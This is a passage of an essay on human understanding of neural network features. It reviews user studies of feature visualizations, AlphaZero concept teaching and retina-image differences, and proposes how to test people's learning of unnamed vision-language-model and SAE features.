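People can learn which images activate a unit without learning why. In the prediction test described earlier, Borowski reported that people were 92% accurate when the examples were natural photographs. If the example photographs all show dogs on grass, a person can pass by choosing the picture with a dog on grass, even if the unit responds only to the dog's ears.

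Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave people a harder task. People saw an image and judged which of two square patches would affect a unit's activation more if covered. With no explanation, they were right about 60% of the time. Showing them synthetic images designed to activate the unit strongly raised this only to 68%. The study found no evidence that these images worked better than simpler alternatives.

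The two experiments differ in more than the question, so the gap between 92% and 68% doesn't measure how much of people's success is superficial. Guessing would be right half the time in both. But the 68% in the second experiment is only eight points above its baseline of 60%, which is a small gain for pictures meant to show what a unit detects.

The chess and retina studies each leave out a different part of the explanation. Schut and colleagues started from a direction inside AlphaZero, so they know which part of the model they were teaching, but they struggled to state the concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put the bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first played it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king and made a later queen sacrifice work. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut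 and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, which would fit many chess moves, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. They then calculated how it relates to named concepts and found links to space and recapturing, which narrow its meaning only a little.

Delavari and colleagues describe the differences clearly but have weaker evidence that the network uses them. They showed that male and female eyes differ in these ways and that people can use the differences, but a network could reach the same answers through other properties that go along with a darker ring. One test would be to lighten the ring in photographs of male eyes, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the network's answer changes. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the trained ophthalmologists, who learned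 real differences between eyes, also learned how the network works.

### Applying the methods to vision-language models

The models in these studies, a chess program and image classifiers, had no language component, but most of the teaching method doesn't depend on that. Some images strongly activate a given feature in a VLM's image encoder and others don't, and a researcher could use both kinds to teach people the feature, as Schut and colleagues used puzzles. Testing the features on a smaller VLM first, and discarding those it can't learn from a few examples, would save people's time. The chess results suggest that people would still fail to learn many of the remaining features.

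The novelty filter is harder to carry over. If captions replaced human games, the filter would find properties that people don't mention, but these may still be easy to describe. The ring around the optic disc, for example, was unknown to ophthalmologists but easy to describe. Researchers would then need to turn each proposed description into a measurement that can fail on new images, as Delavari and colleagues did.

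VLM features also lack an independent source of correct answers. Researchers can check a patient's sex against hospital records and test AlphaZero's ideas in chess games. For an SAE feature, the only correct answer is the feature's own activation, so people might spend an hour learning a feature that arose by chance in one training run. Researchers should retrain the SAE and check whether the feature reappears before they recruit anyone.

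The user study by Chiaburu and colleagues is the closest human evidence on unnamed features, but both features it tested already had names. A study of unnamed features could divide people into three groups. One would learn from a feature's images, one from the best available description of the feature, and one from images grouped at random. Everyone would then sort new images with the examples out of sight, as Kelly's paint chip case suggests. They would also predict which of two edits would change the feature more. People who sorted well but predicted poorly would have learned to recognise a category without learning what the model responds to in it.
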